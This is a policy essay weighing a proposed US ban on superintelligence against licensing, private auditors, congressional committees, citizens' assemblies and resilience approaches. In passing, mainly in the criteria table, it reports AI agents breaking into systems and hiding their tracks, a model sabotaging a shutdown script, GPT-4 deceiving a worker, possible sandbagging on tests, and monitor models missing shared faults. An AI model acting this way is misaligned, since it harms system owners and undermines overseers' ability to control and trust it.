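The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary accompanying their 3 September announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The first wording would also have banned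 artificial general intelligence.

Neither wording specifies which humans a system should be compared with. A leading model of late 2026 might already outperform an average adult in most cognitive domains, but it would lose to the best specialist in many of them. A court would also need a list of domains. A model that outperformed people in 51 out of 100 domains would be illegal, but it would become legal if its developer persuaded the judge to strike two of those 51 from the list.

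A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test that directly. Evaluators could measure some of the abilities it would require, such as hacking, but would then have to argue about whether those abilities together would be enough.

The bill separately bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Crowell & Moring lists three other criteria as part of the definition of superintelligence: accelerating AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing models already meet several of these six criteria.

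| Criterion | Evidence from existing systems | Met already? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal | Yes |
| Deceiving humans | The Hugging Face agents tried to cover their tracks | Yes |
| Accelerating AI research | METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI | Probably |
| Resisting shutdown | OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script in tests in 2025 | In tests |
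| Modifying its own functions | Agents write code for training later models | Depends on the wording |
| Helping to design weapons | Developers' tests show some help, but its practical value is disputed | Disputed |

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all entered other people's systems. MeriTalk reported that the Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error in a test gave it internet access.

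If the ability alone is enough for a model to be banned, the bill would outlaw models that are already on sale. During testing in 2023, GPT-4 told a gig worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. A model that can break into a server can also help the server's owner find the security flaw before an attacker does. A workable version would set a threshold for each criterion, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help in an independent test.

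The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Researchers have repeatedly used a little retraining to recover knowledge supposedly deleted from models, so for now removing a capability may require withdrawing the model.

Britain's ban on human reproductive cloning is a good precedent for acting early. A High Court ruling exposed a gap in the law on 15 November 2001, and Parliament closed it by 4 December, before anyone was known to have cloned a person. But the new law made it an offence to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, which a doctor can recognise as illegal before doing it, whereas a developer cannot know beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence. The sponsors could reply that this is why a pause is needed, to stop every large run until somebody has worked out how to predict which ones will.

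### The price of pausing alone

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). Casar also expects medical breakthroughs, and says the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is a fair answer about the pause, since hospitals could keep using existing models, but the precursor ban might take those models away.

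The bill's critics in the technology industry also object to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Trump argued for racing at the United Nations in September, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. Building a department would take longer than that, so China could overtake the United States during a pause.

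However, a shortage of chips would slow Chinese developers, and they would have fewer new American models to copy. Under the bill, American foreign policy would aim to prevent superintelligence everywhere through agreements and export controls. Sanders also thinks that nobody wins by building a system nobody can control. He is right about that, but less advanced systems could still give their owner a military advantage, and the pause would stop the United States from building those too.

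The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, endorsed the bill. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Under the bill, the government would judge when that had happened, instead of each company.

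### Other versions of a ban

Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, also plans to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a series of federal safeguards was in place. Like the precursor list, the ban depends on what a model can do. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by the company's own count, so Khanna's bill would need to specify how much of the work people must still do.

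His proposed criminal penalties for employees would be easier to apply. They would cover deploying an unauthorised system or disabling a technical safeguard, and an engineer can recognise either act before committing it.

Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. He also wants mandatory reporting of breaches and an independent safety agency. Congress usually gives the heads of independent agencies fixed terms so that a president cannot replace them at will, as he can a cabinet secretary. The Supreme Court has been weakening that protection since 2020, so El-Sayed's agency might be less independent than he intends.

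In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to ban superintelligent AI without waiting for "another warning shot". The argument for acting early is that society normally learns from accidents but might not survive the first serious one with a superintelligence. ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries. One supporter of a British ban, quoted by Pinsent Masons, called a superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

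In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). This is better than a permanent ban because the legislature would agree in advance on what should end the ban if it proved too cautious. But scientists could hardly reach a consensus while AI companies redact the relevant evidence.

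### Permission before training

Under the three state frontier laws, a company may train any model as long as it files the required documents. Under a licensing system, a developer would describe the planned training run, its security and its tests, and could start only with a regulator's approval. The licence could also be staged, requiring the developer to pause at agreed points in training, test the model and continue only if the results were acceptable. Sam Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency in May 2023.

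Americans already accept this kind of control over aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, but it took decades to develop.

| Field | Starting point | Later step | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | First powered flight, 1903 | Federal certification of aircraft and pilots, 1926 | 23 |
| Medicines | First national drug law, 1906 | Government approval required before sale, 1962 | 56 |
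| Nuclear power | Private reactors allowed, 1954 | Separate safety regulator opens, 1975 | 21 |

Disasters led to both big steps in drug regulation. Congress first required safety testing in 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. It passed a stricter law in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe.

The rules for drug trials are a closer model for AI than the rules for drug sales. A company that wants to give people a new drug for the first time must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The FDA can also halt a trial already under way. A similar rule for AI would cover models in training and internal use, where governments now have the least power. The waiting period would add a month to projects that companies plan much further ahead.

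New institutions should avoid the delays of nuclear licensing. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and got it in February 2012. At the recent rate, METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, would double almost 12 times in that period.

The regulator might also come to serve the companies it licenses, which economists call capture. AI regulation is unusually vulnerable because the regulator would have to recruit from a handful of laboratories, and many of its staff would hope to return to them. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Licences can also keep out competitors, and OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals when Altman asked for them.

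Requiring licences only for the largest training runs would reduce the second problem, because developers with small budgets don't attempt them. Congress could address the first by learning from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs. An AI licensing agency should have no duty to promote AI. It should publish the reasons for its decisions, and its staff should have to wait before joining an AI developer.

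Presidents can capture a regulator too. An agency that can block a project by doing nothing would be a stronger weapon against an unpopular company than the export letter Anthropic received in June. A firm deadline for decisions, with written reasons for any extension, would make such abuse easier to challenge in court.

### Private regulators under public supervision

Governments could also license private regulators. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in 2019 under the name "regulatory markets". The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a serious accident. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, which would choose its own methods to achieve that outcome. Regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and would lose their licences if their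 clients caused too much harm.

The idea addresses the shortage of expertise, because a private regulator can match the laboratories' salaries. The verification bodies in the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 are cautious versions of it. Senator Mark Warner would keep more of the work in government, with a testing process led by its standards institute.

The EU has relied on private "notified bodies" to check medical devices since the 1990s. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The fraud came to light in 2010, and the EU adopted stricter rules in 2017 and applied them in 2021. In a market like this, the developer chooses and pays its regulator, so a regulator may find it easiest to attract clients by checking them less strictly. If the first harm is a catastrophe, it will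 be too late to identify a bad regulator by the harm it failed to prevent.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better incentives make auditors' reports more accurate. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided factories into two groups. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Any AI law could copy the random assignment and the central fund, although a frontier model is much harder to recheck than factory emissions.

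### Rules that adjust themselves

Legislatures could also write rules that tighten without another legislative vote. A statute might require stronger security as soon as independent tests show that a model can complete 24-hour tasks half the time. The nearest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote that binds all of them, without ratifying a new treaty, and they first did so in 1990. But countries did not agree to the protocol until 13 years after chemists warned of the danger.

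Measuring the trigger is harder for AI than for chemicals. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours and the upper end of its range is 66 hours, so a 24-hour trigger would apply if the law used the upper end but not if it used the central estimate. With a doubling time of four months, using the upper end would start the rule about ten months earlier. A developer that wants to avoid the rule also has a reason to want a low score, and a model may deliberately do badly on the test.

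The best answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that the stricter duty begins when nobody can rule out that a model has reached the level. This would sometimes impose safeguards too early, but the developer could remove them by producing better evidence, and so would have a reason to pay for better tests.

Expiry dates force a review, but they also let safety rules lapse by accident. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme that inspected high-risk chemical plants for their security against terrorism, and the inspectors lost their authority. An AI law could instead keep its safety duties in force until Congress replaced them, and set expiry dates only for concessions to industry, such as a freeze on state laws.

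### Experts for Congress

In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. According to Lau and colleagues, it intends to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise the rest of Congress. But a caucus is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas, and House rules don't allow it its own budget or staff.

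A select committee would be stronger, and the House can create one by a simple majority, without the Senate or the president. The House set up its select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023, and the committee held its first hearing seven weeks later. It can investigate but cannot send bills to the floor. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a similar panel on AI.

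A joint committee of both houses could do more, judging by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. That committee could write legislation, and the Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to keep it "fully and currently informed". It also became one of the nuclear industry's most reliable supporters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Term limits for members would make a joint committee on AI less likely to become a similar supporter of the AI industry. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed such a committee but lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position on the proposal.

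Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, proposes reviving the US Digital Service to advise federal agencies on AI. President Obama set up the original in 2014, within a year of the failed launch of the government's health-insurance website. It recruited technologists for a few years at a time. People are often more willing to accept a lower salary for two years than for a whole career.

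### AI tools for regulators

A regulator could use AI systems to read the logs of thousands of agents, which a few dozen officials cannot do themselves. OpenAI already uses AI systems to search its own records for misconduct. With similar tools, a regulator could also compare incident reports from different companies, notice when the same fault appears at several of them, and check a developer's claims against its raw test results.

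When the American stock market briefly collapsed in May 2010, nobody could quickly reconstruct who had sold what. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the creation of a single database of trades, but brokers didn't begin reporting to it until June 2020. Most of the delay came from disputes over contractors, costs and privacy, and an AI agency would face the same disputes over developers' logs.

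AI tools can find more problems than officials would find alone, but the regulator would probably have to rent the tools from the companies it regulates. A model might miss faults it shares with the model it is checking, or its developer might have trained it to overlook them. Using models from several suppliers and having staff recheck a random sample would help, but a clean result would still be weak evidence that rare errors are absent. If the tools cleared 100,000 records and staff found no mistakes in a sample of 300, up to about 1,000 of the cleared records could still be wrong.

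### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly would ask members of the public whether they want superintelligence, which none of these other institutions would do. Perhaps 100 people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, would hear from experts on all sides, discuss the question over several weekends and vote on recommendations.

Ireland used a citizens' assembly to break a long deadlock over abortion. Its 99 members began work in November 2016 and recommended reform the following April, and two-thirds of voters approved it in a referendum in May 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of the 149 proposals.

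Several smaller exercises have dealt with AI. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each deliberated for five days. Most jurors valued accuracy over explanations from AI used in medicine, but gave explanations at least as much weight in hiring and criminal justice. Their answer is more useful than a poll's would be because they had to weigh accuracy against explanations. In 2023, 11 members of the public who followed the events around Britain's AI Safety Summit recommended a global governing body for AI. The same year, Meta commissioned a forum of about 1,500 people in four countries. Many participants accepted chatbots that learn from past conversations, as long as users know about it. Meta chose the subject, and nobody asked the participants whether the company should build more powerful systems.

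A citizens' jury could decide how large a risk of disaster from superintelligence is worth taking for a given benefit, a question on which engineers have no special authority. Jurors could answer it even if critics are right that ordinary people cannot judge technical questions, such as when superintelligence will arrive. The jury's recommendations would need a guaranteed response, such as a vote in Congress within 90 days. Otherwise the government could weaken or drop them, as France's did with many proposals from its 2019–2020 citizens' convention on climate.

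### Resilience and ordinary regulators

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most institutions designed for superintelligence would be a mistake. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where errors are dangerous. That would give governments time to learn from experience.

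They also argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands makes society more fragile. Such limits are hard to enforce as models become cheaper, and they concentrate power in the companies that are allowed to build them. If one of those companies fails, everybody is exposed. They propose instead to make society better at absorbing harm, whoever causes it. Governments would strengthen computer security, help defenders use AI to find flaws, protect whistleblowers, collect reports of accidents and invest in their own expertise. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors, with the FDA overseeing medical AI and banking supervisors overseeing AI in banks.

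Governments support this view. According to Forkast, all G20 members endorsed principles in early September 2026 that advise against creating AI-specific regulators and favour applying each sector's existing rules. Sanders and Casar announced their bill the next day.

The Medicare breach partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because ordinary security work on the portal would have stopped the agent and any human intruder who tried the same thing. Resilience, unlike a Department of AI, is also useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2028, in 2050 or never.

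Their argument is weakest when AI laboratories use AI in their own research. Slow adoption protects hospitals and banks from untested AI, but a developer can use a model to design its successor without first persuading a cautious customer. METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest that this kind of use is already speeding up progress. No sector regulator is responsible for it either, because the work doesn't fall within any one sector. And if a system could find new security flaws faster than defenders could repair the old ones, improving security would no longer be enough.

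Congress could leave AI in hospitals, banks and cars to the regulators who already know those fields, and create one small agency to oversee very large training runs and the use of frontier models inside the companies that build them. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still object to giving this agency licensing powers, but they would have less reason to if it began with the power to inspect and to order short halts, and Congress added licensing only after inspectors had found something that justified it.
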